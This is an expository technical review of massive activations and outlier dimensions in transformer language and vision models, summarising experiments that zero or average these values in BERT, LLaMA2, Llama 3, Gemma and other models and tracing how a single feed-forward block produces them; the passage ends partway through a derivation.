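# Sensitivity of Transformers to Changes in Massive Activations and Outlier Dimensions

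## What are massive activations and outlier dimensions?

Massive activations are individual values inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, that are thousands of times larger than most of the values around them. In LLaMA2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, at most four of the about 40,000 values in each layer are massive when the input is short. Massive activations occur at the same few positions in the model's internal vectors, and usually belong to the first token of the input or to a punctuation mark. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and showed that LLaMA2-7B can no longer predict text when the four massive values are set to zero, whereas zeroing four ordinary values does not hurt its predictions.

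An outlier dimension, a related and older idea, is a position in the vector that stands out in many layers, either for the values that appear there or for the weights that write to it. Research on model compression uses a third concept, the outlier feature, and people often confuse the three.

### How a layer adds to the residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and looks up a vector for each. In LLaMA2-7B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates, which papers in this field also call channels, dimensions or features. The vector then passes through 32 layers, each of which computes an update from it and adds the update to it. This running sum of the initial vector and the updates is called the residual stream, and its value at a given depth is the token's hidden state. An activation is the value of one coordinate in one token's hidden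 state.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information from one token to another. It consists of several heads, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights:

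Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √m) V

where m is the length of the query and key vectors. In a language model a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, which leaves the first token with nothing to attend to but itself.

The feed-forward block treats each token separately. In the Llama models and their many relatives it has the form

FFN(x) = D (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

The matrices G and U widen the vector, the matrix D brings it back to its original length, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is smooth, close to zero when z is very negative, and close to z when z is large and positive.

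Both blocks read a rescaled copy of the stream. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, who count the two blocks of each layer separately, the step through block i is

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ))

and after i blocks the stream holds

hᵢ₊₁ = h₁ + F₁(RMSNorm(h₁)) + … + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(hᵢ)).

Because each block only adds to the residual stream, a very large number added by one block stays there until another block adds a number of similar size and opposite sign.

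RMSNorm is the rescaling step. It divides a vector by its root mean square, which is the typical size of its coordinates, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale wⱼ. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, write it as

x̃ⱼ = wⱼ xⱼ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σₖ xₖ² + ε)

where d is the number of coordinates and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the older version, first subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation σ and adds a learned bias:

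x̃ⱼ = gⱼ (xⱼ − μ) / σ + bⱼ

A massive activation changes this rescaling for every coordinate of its token. For example, if a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of which hold 2,622 and 1,547 (the two largest magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B) while the rest are near 0.2, its root mean square is about 48. Before applying the learned scale, RMSNorm reduces 2,622 to about 55, 1,547 to about 33, and 0.2 to about 0.004. The next block therefore receives a vector that is near zero in all but two coordinates. Sun and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern when they plotted the normalised states in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B.

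Most current language models normalise before each block (pre-norm). BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, and its close relatives normalise afterwards (post-norm), so the next layer receives the output of a LayerNorm as its hidden state. Much of the early evidence on outliers comes from BERT, and this difference limits how directly that evidence applies to the Llama models.

### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and outlier features

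Sun and colleagues (2024) count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. They call the definition loose. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, turned it into a strict pair of conditions,

max|h| > 100 and max|h| ≥ 1000 · median|h|

and applied it to eighteen models.

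In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest activation magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3, while the median is 0.2 and 99 percent of the values are below about 1.1. The fifth largest is 156.9, large but less than 800 times the median. All four massive values are on two coordinates, 1415 and 2533. One pair is at the first token and the other is at the first period or newline. An input with no period or newline has only the pair at the first token.

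Massive activations vary little from one input to another. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, and the next largest in magnitude averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83. By contrast, an activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sun and colleagues (2026) call a token that carries massive activations a spike token; every other token is an ordinary token.

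The BERT studies identified outlier dimensions by a different measurement. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for them in the weights. In each layer of BERT, they marked the coordinates where the learned scale and bias of the last LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the mean. A coordinate marked in at least half of the layers counted as an outlier. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. They loosened the rule for other models, requiring only a third of the layers for BERT-large and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT.

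Because BERT normalises at the end of each layer, these weights act directly on the hidden state of every token. In a brief check, Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier coordinates for up to 95 percent of the tokens in WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, only one or two tokens in thousands carry the extreme values. Which coordinates become outliers seems to depend on chance during training, since two copies of BERT-base from different repositories have their outliers at different coordinates.

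Outlier features are studied in research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. These features are coordinates that are large at many tokens, and they make quantization harder because the low-precision format has to cover a wider range. Sun and colleagues (2024) used a definition from Tim Dettmers and colleagues (2022). The magnitude at the coordinate must exceed 6.0 at more than 25 percent of layers and 6 percent of tokens, on more than 90 out of 100 sequences. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a coordinate with massive activations.

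The thresholds explain much of this. Two spike tokens in a sequence of 4,096 make up 0.05 percent of the tokens, so a coordinate can reach 2,622 at one of them and still fall far short of the 6 percent threshold. The reverse also occurs. In a large vision transformer from the MAE family, coordinate 927 is uniformly large across all image patches, but there are no massive activations.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions partly overlap. Coordinates 1415 and 2533 stand out in most layers of LLaMA2-7B, so they are outlier dimensions in the broad sense, although they are not outlier features. In LLaMA2-13B, coordinate 2100 carries massive activations and also has an outlying normalisation weight that earlier researchers identified as critical for the model.

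### Where the values appear

The largest values follow a trajectory through the model's layers that Sun and colleagues (2026) call "rise-plateau-fall". In LLaMA2-7B, they appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The step-up block, which first writes these values, is the feed-forward block of layer 2 (block 4 of 64). Its unusual weights produce them in a single step. The feed-forward block of layer 31 (block 62) cancels them by writing values of the same size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to those coordinates.

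Newer models often show the same curve at other depths. In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the step-up comes at block 14 of 72, in the seventh layer, and the values fall at blocks 70 and 72. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also located the rise at layer 7 in the smaller Qwen3-4B, and found that the first token's hidden state then kept almost the same direction across later layers and across inputs.

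Some models depart from this pattern. In Phi-2 and OPT the values build up over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they climb in several steps. Owen and colleagues found that the largest values keep rising with depth in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, which normalise both before and after each block. In Gemma-3 they can pass 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit floating-point format often used to run such models, and the computation then produces infinities.

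Models also differ in which tokens spike. Sun and colleagues (2024) sorted theirs into three groups:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token carries massive activations.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first period or newline carries them as well.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

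Massive activations occur at a few fixed coordinates in each model. These are 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions largely preserves where they occur and their values, though in Mixtral-8x7B the newline token lost its massive activations.

At the start of the input, position matters more than the token's identity. Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each token in the vocabulary first and found that 99.65 percent became spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B and 98.4 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. The same tokens rarely spiked in later positions. Mao and colleagues fed LLaMA-3.2-1B strings of five randomly drawn tokens. In one string, the first token was the Czech word "stejně", and only that token developed massive activations.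 The phenomenon held in all six of their models, which came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families and ranged from one to 32 billion parameters.

Many tokenizers can put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text. Sun and colleagues (2024) mostly left it out, whereas Owen and colleagues ran every model with and without it. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models had massive activations only when the BOS token was present. Gemma-3 had them either way, but they were much smaller without it. Qwen3-4B doesn't use a BOS token, but its first token still has massive activations.

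Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on content words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. They found none in OLMo-2-7B when the BOS token was included. The description "the first token and the punctuation" therefore fits most of the models studied but is wrong for several.

### Attention sinks, interventions and linear models

Spike tokens usually double as attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning. Sun and colleagues (2026) count a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token sequence receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, and they report the fraction of heads that have one. In LLaMA2-7B, attention visibly concentrates from layer 3, right after the massive activations appear, and on the same two tokens. Sinks do not require such large spikes,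 because some networks trained with a different normalisation keep their sinks but have far smaller spikes.

Researchers usually measure damage to a language model by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual next token. Lower is better. LLaMA2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText, which is about the same uncertainty as choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

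Zeroing sets chosen values to zero and lets the computation continue. Sun and colleagues (2024) zero massive activations once, in the hidden state where they first appear, and pass the altered state to the next layer. Kovaleva and colleagues zero the LayerNorm scale and bias of an outlier dimension in all layers, which removes the coordinate at every token. This is a much broader intervention, and results from the two procedures are not interchangeable. Mean replacement sets the chosen values to their average over many inputs, 100 sequences in the work on LLaMA2. Unlike zeroing, it distinguishes whether a network depends on a value being present from whether it depends on the value varying with the input.

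Small changes call for other tools. Write f for the map from a token's hidden state before a layer to its hidden state after it, with the other tokens fixed. The Jacobian J at a state h₀ is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate, and for a small change δ it predicts

f(h₀ + δ) ≈ f(h₀) + Jδ

The state h₀ is the operating point. A local linear model approximates the layer near that point with a matrix and, optionally, an added constant. The formula above is one such model, with matrix J and constant f(h₀) − Jh₀. Linear maps are easy to analyse and to combine across layers, but a local linear model may not stay accurate when δ is large. The layer's gain for a small change δ is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, ‖f(h₀ + δ) − f(h₀)‖ / ‖δ‖. It depends on both h₀ and the direction of δ.

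Zeroing the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B moves the hidden state by 2,622, while zeroing a median one moves it by 0.2, about 13,000 times less. Because these changes differ in both location and size, the fact that zeroing the largest activation ruins the model doesn't show which of two explanations is right. The network may have a very high gain on a few coordinates, in which case a local linear model would have to capture those coordinates with great care. Or the gain there may be ordinary or even low, and zeroing may push the state so far from its operating point that no local model applies. A small change to coordinate 1415 would have a large effect for its size under the first explanation, but an ordinary or small effect under the second.

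## How badly do models fail when these values are changed?

The damage ranges from none to complete collapse, depending on the model and on what replaces the values. Setting the massive activations to zero leaves Llama models and Mistral-7B unable to predict text, but barely affects GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-4 and some of the Gemma models. Setting them to their averages does almost no harm in any of these models. BERT and its relatives perform much worse without their outlier dimensions, but BERT regains nearly all of its accuracy on practical tasks if it is trained further after the removal.

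### BERT and its relatives

In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues tested six models of the BERT family by setting the LayerNorm scale and bias at the outlier dimensions to zero in every layer. These models learn to fill in hidden words, so the researchers hid 15 percent of the tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles and measured the cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of the perplexity. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen other dimensions and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

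| Model | Weights set to zero | Loss, intact model | Loss without random dimensions | Loss without outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

RoBERTa degraded the most. Its loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, equivalent to perplexity rising from about 7 to about 2,600. Disabling only one of its two outlier dimensions, the one with the larger effect, changed just 24 weights and raised the loss to 5.23.

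In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the intact RoBERTa restored four of six hidden words and chose plausible substitutes for the other two. It did about as well with two random dimensions disabled, but with the two outlier dimensions disabled, most of its guesses were nonsense and it also changed words that were visible in the input.

The size of the weights explains only part of the damage. In BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing the 24 pairs of scale and bias with the largest biases, wherever they occurred in the model, raised the loss from 2.30 to 3.42. Zeroing the 24 pairs with the largest scales raised it only to 2.74, while zeroing the 24 pairs at the two outlier dimensions raised it to 4.53. Zeroing the outlier dimensions in only the first layer or only the last had little or no effect, but the loss grew as more layers were included. Most of the harm seems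 to come from removing the same coordinate repeatedly as the state passes through the network.

Other models of the period reacted similarly, though to different degrees. Disabling two dimensions raised the loss of ELECTRA from 4.8 to 8.1, of XLNet from 5.2 to 8.4, and of BART, on a summarisation task, from 3.1 to 4.4. GPT-2 normalises before each block, so Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed output weights of its feed-forward blocks instead. Removing one dimension raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six together raised its perplexity more than 300-fold.

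### Recovery through further training

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two outlier dimensions of BERT-base after fine-tuning it (training it further) on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. The score on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, dropped 44.1 points from 88.8. The score on CoLA, a test of grammaticality, dropped 32.3 points from 56.8, and accuracy on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, dropped 27.9 points from 84.1. Disabling random pairs of other dimensions changed the scores by between −1.1 and +0.5 points.

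Disabling the two dimensions together does more harm than their separate effects added together. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify sentences as positive or negative, disabling dimension 308 lowered the score by 0.6 points and disabling dimension 381 lowered it by 3.4, but disabling both lowered it by 20.8. Tests on single dimensions can therefore badly underestimate the harm from disabling several at once.

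When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning, the STS-B score dropped by only 1.6 points, and no score dropped by more than 2.9. This shows that the outlier dimensions hold little that BERT needs for these tasks and can't get from its other weights. Scores seem to drop much more when the dimensions are disabled after fine-tuning because the other weights were trained on states with unusual values at coordinates 308 and 381, and work badly on states without them. Four passes through each task's training data were enough to readjust those weights.

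Fine-tuning on GLUE is a lenient test, though. Earlier work found that even a BERT with random weights can learn GLUE tasks fairly well. A nearly full score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the damaged model kept everything it had learned, or that it could relearn to predict hidden words as well as before.

### Outlier dimensions and token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT-base experiment over five fine-tuning runs. Removing the two outlier dimensions lowered average MNLI accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 84.5. Removing the outlier dimensions also lowered the average STS-B score from 89.0 to 35.7, with a standard deviation of 15.3 between runs. The direction of the effect is reliable, but the earlier study's figure of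 44.1 points is only one result from a wide range.

Puccetti and colleagues also made the damage part of their definition. They count a dimension with unusually large weights as an outlier only if removing it harms accuracy on MNLI, or on a comparable task, at least five times more. This makes sense for studying dimensions whose removal is harmful, but it means that the harm from removing outliers is true by definition in their work, not a separate finding.

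Their explanation for the harm starts from the fact that a few tokens make up much of any text. They ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and compared each token's hidden state with how often that token occurs in a corpus close to BERT's training data. In dimensions 308 and 381, the size of the value correlated with the token's frequency far more strongly than in random dimensions. Without these two dimensions, BERT also predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom when it filled in masked words.

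Removal did not always do the most harm in the layers where the correlation was strong. For dimension 381, both the correlation and the harm peaked in layers 4 to 6. For dimension 308, the correlation was strong in the early layers, but removal hurt the prediction of hidden words most near the end of the network.

Attention may link the two. In many of the intact BERT's attention heads, most tokens attend to punctuation and to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a sentence or passage. When Puccetti and colleagues removed the outlier dimensions, this pattern vanished from the tenth layer in their example. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with large values at the outlier coordinates also tended to receive more attention. They hypothesize that the damaged model fails because it can no longer concentrate attention on these tokens.

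To test whether frequency causes the effect, they trained three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights, on different versions of the same text:

- With a separator after every sentence, the model reached 79.6 percent on MNLI, and removing its most harmful dimension lowered this to 66.9.
- With a separator only at the end of each 256-token passage, which made separators about ten times rarer, accuracy fell from 79.2 to 47.4 percent.
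- With a separator after every sentence and half of the occurrences of common tokens replaced by random rare ones, accuracy fell only from 76.8 to 74.4 percent.

The result with the rare tokens supports the frequency explanation. The result with fewer separators is harder to reconcile with it, because the damage grew even though the separator became much less frequent. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model had only one harmful dimension and so depended on it more. They also concede that swapping in random words made the third model worse overall, which could account for part of its smaller drop.

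Token frequency is therefore a plausible contributor in BERT, but these experiments don't establish it as the main cause. It also can't fully explain massive activations in the Llama models, where almost any token develops them if it comes first in the input.

Sensitivity to removing outlier dimensions develops during training. Puccetti and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of one BERT-base model across two million training steps. Removing the dimension whose loss did the most harm made a clear difference only after about 80,000 steps.

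### Zeroing and averaging in LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues (2024) changed far fewer numbers. They set the massive activations to zero in the output of just one layer, layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. This changes at most four values per input in the 7B model and two in the 13B model.

The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose from 5.47 to infinity on WikiText, and it was also infinite on C4, a collection of web pages, and PG-19, a collection of old books. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Three of these tests offer two possible answers and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 40 percent. The perplexity of LLaMA2-13B rose from 4.88 to 5,729 on WikiText, and its average accuracy fell from 71.94 to 37.50 percent. For comparison, a model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary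 the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000.

The infinite perplexity is probably due partly to the arithmetic used to compute it. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B in 2025, the model was still useless, but its perplexity on WikiText was finite, at about 8,100 without a BOS token and about 9,000 with one.

Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size. They report that this caused no drop in performance, but give no figures.

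Setting the massive activations to their averages, by contrast, barely changed performance. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47 on WikiText and rose from 7.85 to 7.86 on C4 and from 8.57 to 8.59 on PG-19. Its accuracy was 68.94 percent. LLaMA2-13B's perplexity did not change on any of the three datasets, and its accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points.

LLaMA2 needs a large value to be present, but makes almost no use of how this value varies from input to input. Sun and colleagues compare the massive activations to a bias term, a constant that a network adds to its computation whatever the input.

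### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, show a similar contrast. Sun and colleagues tested the large version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. They changed its two largest massive activations at layer 13, where these first appear, and measured its accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs. Accuracy dropped significantly when they set the activations to zero, but only negligibly when they replaced them with their mean values.

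Puccetti and colleagues disabled two outlier dimensions throughout another vision transformer, from Google. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures, fell from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. Disabling two random dimensions instead left it at 92.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, disabling the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy from 98.6 to 98.5 percent. The researchers suggest that ten classes lie so far apart in the model's hidden states that it can still distinguish them without the two dimensions. A test can thus be too easy to reveal the damage. They also found no outlier dimensions in a model of protein sequences or in one of recorded speech. They attribute this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, which would fit their frequency explanation.

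Sun and colleagues also tried a more drastic form of mean replacement. Some versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, add four learned tokens, called registers, to the image patches. In the largest version, the massive activations all occur in one register. Sun and colleagues replaced every value of every register with its average over 10,000 images, at the output of every layer. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 87.0 percent in the largest version and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the three smaller ones. The entire registers therefore work as constants, not just their coordinates with extreme values.

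Models without massive activations can also show this tolerance. The base and large MAE models have none, and they kept their accuracy when Sun and colleagues fixed the vector of an extra token in the same way.

### Removing the weights behind the values

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) removed the weights that produce the massive activations. The feed-forward block computes Dh, where h = SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux, so each coordinate of h depends on one row of G and one row of U. Oh and colleagues fed each model a BOS token and found the five largest coordinates of h in the early layer where massive activations first appear. They call the corresponding rows of G and U massive weights. Llama-3-8B has 40,960 of these weights, about 0.0005 percent of the model.

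In one experiment they zeroed these rows. In another they kept only these rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices, which removes thousands of times more weights. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText and, after the semicolon, the average accuracy on the five tests that Sun and colleagues used.

| Model | Intact | Five rows zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75; 73.0% | 104.57; 39.4% | 10.15; 71.0% |
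| Llama-3-70B | 2.68; 80.1% | 11,136; 38.9% | 3.47; 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41; 81.3% | 1,786; 38.1% | 2.47; 76.4% |

Without the five rows, even the 405-billion-parameter model scored near chance, and an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B just repeated the user's prompt.

The experiment by Oh and colleagues supports the claim that producing the massive activations is the most important thing this one block does. This is narrower than their conclusion that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights. The other rows also contribute, since Llama-3-70B lost 20.7 points of accuracy with only five rows left, and models of that size needed about 30 rows to keep their performance. The experiment does not include a control that removes five randomly chosen rows, but losing five of the other rows would probably do little, since Llama-3-8B still scored 71.0 percent after losing all of them at once.

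Sensitivity differed between model families. Every Llama model got noticeably worse after three rows were zeroed, and Mistral-7B broke down after five. Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token through two of eight feed-forward blocks in every layer, declined considerably after 50 rows were zeroed but did not break down completely. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium reacted differently from each other. Google's Gemma-2 models kept almost all of their accuracy even when Oh and colleagues zeroed both of the layer's matrices entirely.

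A model can also learn to depend less on these rows. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B while randomly switching off the massive weights, with a probability that started at 80 percent and gradually fell to zero. They then zeroed the three most important rows. With a fine-tuning method called DoRA, Llama-3-8B still scored 72.7 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. With the more common method LoRA, the gain was much smaller, from 40.4 to 47.7 percent. The DoRA result resembles the recovery of BERT, since 579 training steps made the model largely independent of weights that had seemed indispensable.

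*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports the effect of zeroing massive values at two points in the feed-forward block. Zeroing them at the block's output, just before they are added to the residual stream, raised WikiText perplexity from 6.94 to 21,601 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.52 to 71,836 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 14.80 to 14.91 in GPT-2. Zeroing them one step earlier, in the intermediate vector, raised perplexity only to 7.15 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.64 in Qwen2.5-7B.

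This is puzzling because zeroing an intermediate coordinate removes the same contribution to a token as zeroing the matching rows of G and U, which ruined the Llama models in the other study. The results may differ because the two groups removed different amounts. In Llama-3.2-3B, only one intermediate value, 499, was above 100, and the next largest was 37. Removing the 499 lowered the largest value in the block's output from 328 to 24, which is no longer a massive activation but is still large for a hidden state and may be enough to serve the same function. Oh and colleagues removed at least three coordinates in the cases where they saw serious harm.

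Some of the numbers that Raman and colleagues report are also odd. One of their tables gives the intact Llama-3.2-3B a WikiText perplexity of 5.57, and another gives 7.83. For one intervention, they report the same value, 1,301,562.25, for Llama-3.1-8B on C4 and LLaMA2-13B on WikiText. Until someone repeats the experiment, the finding that removing massive activations at the intermediate step is harmless deserves less weight than the results that agree across several groups.

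Another experiment by Raman and colleagues resembles the early work on BERT. In Llama-3.2-3B, they took the normalisation scales that were more than two standard deviations from average and set them to the mean. Perplexity rose from 7.83 to 61.95, compared with 8.04 when they changed the same number of random scales. When they changed only the scales more than six standard deviations from average, it rose to 8.35. In this model, then, the harm came from a broader group of unusual scales and not just from a few extreme ones. However, unusual weights are not always the important ones. When they changed the outlying channels of the query, key and value matrices at the two-standard-deviation threshold, perplexity rose to 10.97, while changing random channels raised it to 14.04.

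### Which models survive?

In 2025, Owen and colleagues repeated Sun and colleagues' zeroing and mean-replacement experiments on eighteen models, and the results varied far more than expected from the LLaMA2 experiments. The table shows WikiText perplexity before and after zeroing, with a BOS token at the start of the input.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no harm** | | |
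| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| **Serious harm** | | |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| **Collapse** | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
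| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The change did little harm to eight models. Across WikiText, C4 and PG-19, the largest increase in perplexity among them was 27 percent, for Gemma-3-1B on PG-19. Six models collapsed. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did worse than random guessing, with perplexities far larger than the number of tokens in their vocabularies, because they became confident in wrong answers. The eighteenth model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations to remove.

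Size does not predict the outcome, since Gemma-3 survived with one billion and twelve billion parameters but not with four billion. The design of the feed-forward block predicts it better. Of the five models without the gated form used in the Llama models, four survived, and Falcon-7B was seriously damaged but did not collapse. All six models that collapsed have the gated form, but Phi-4 and three Gemma models also have it and survived.

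Owen and colleagues noticed a weak pattern in which models tend to be fragile if their largest values rise abruptly with depth, stay flat and then fall abruptly. LLaMA2-7B fits this pattern. In Falcon-7B the rise and fall are a little more gradual, and in Falcon-2-11B the values climb in several steps. Gemma-7B is an exception, because it collapses even though its values peak in the last layer. Owen and colleagues say they have not found a clear indicator of which removals are harmful.

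Some models may have kept working because of how the experiment was designed. It zeroes massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B a single block writes them, so later layers do not restore them. In Phi-2 and OPT the values build up over many layers, and the layers after the intervention may write them again. A model could then keep working because the intervention was incomplete rather than because it doesn't need the values. GPT-2 gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since the single zeroing barely affected it, but it performed very badly in 2021 when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled six of its dimensions in all layers. That intervention affected every token, however, so it is only indirect evidence.

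In Gemma-2, the measured damage can depend heavily on the method. Oh and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in this family when they removed the massive weights, but Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations in Gemma-2-2B raised its perplexity from 8.05 to 101.73. The two results may be compatible. The largest values in Gemma-2-2B keep growing with depth, so disabling one early feed-forward block may not remove them, and multiple-choice tests can miss damage that shows up in perplexity.

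Mean replacement left perplexity on WikiText almost unchanged in all seventeen models when the BOS token was present. Without it, there were small exceptions in the Gemma-3 family, such as a rise from 8.47 to 9.00 in the four-billion-parameter model. Owen and colleagues used separate averages for the first token and for later tokens because the values at these positions differ greatly in size. Sun and colleagues had already found in two models that mean replacement does little harm, and this result holds much more widely than the collapse after zeroing.

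Gemma models depend heavily on the BOS token. Without it, Gemma-7B has no massive activations, and its perplexity on WikiText is about 311 million, even with nothing altered inside the model. The missing massive activations may explain this failure, but they can't fully explain what happens in Gemma-2-9B. Leaving out the BOS token raises that model's perplexity from 6.38 to 122.60, while zeroing the massive activations and keeping the token raises it only to 7.09. Most of the benefit Gemma-2-9B gets from the token must therefore come from something other than the massive activations that the intervention removed.

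## How does a network produce such large values?

In most models that researchers have traced, one feed-forward block near the start of the network produces the massive activations. Its weights strongly amplify inputs that point in one direction, and the first token of a text nearly always points far enough in that direction to trigger this. It is less clear why training produces such weights. Weight decay limits how large the values grow, and some evidence suggests that large values help keep gradients small.

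### Writing and cancelling

In LLaMA2-7B, the simplest case, one feed-forward block writes the massive activations and another cancels them. Sun and colleagues (2026) found one or two step-up blocks near the start of every Llama and Qwen model they traced. Qwen2.5 7B has two, the feed-forward blocks of its fourth and fifth layers. Before the step-up, a spike token's values are about as large as any other token's.

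The number of step-down blocks, the late blocks that cancel the values, also varies. Qwen2.5 14B has four, while Qwen3 14B has only one, an attention block. The cancellation may not always be final. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues saw massive activations appear again at the first token in the last two layers, and they offer no detailed explanation.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

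The step-up block computes D (SiLU(Gx̃) ⊙ Ux̃), where x̃ is the normalised hidden state. If we fold the learned scale of RMSNorm into G and U, x̃ always has length √d. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the SiLU function leaves the vector Gx̃ almost unchanged when the token is a spike token. Dropping SiLU gives, for output coordinate k,

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ · x̃)(uᵢ · x̃) = x̃ᵀ Qₖ x̃, with Qₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ gᵢ uᵢᵀ

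where gᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of G and U. This is a quadratic form, so doubling x̃ would quadruple the output. Its value depends only on the symmetric part of Qₖ, which is Sₖ = (Qₖ + Qₖᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and the quadratic form is the sum of each eigenvalue times the squared projection of x̃ onto its eigenvector.

For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue λₖ is far larger than all the others. Writing s for its unit eigenvector and θ for the angle between s and x̃,

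yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x̃)² = λₖ (√d cos θ)² = λₖ d cos² θ

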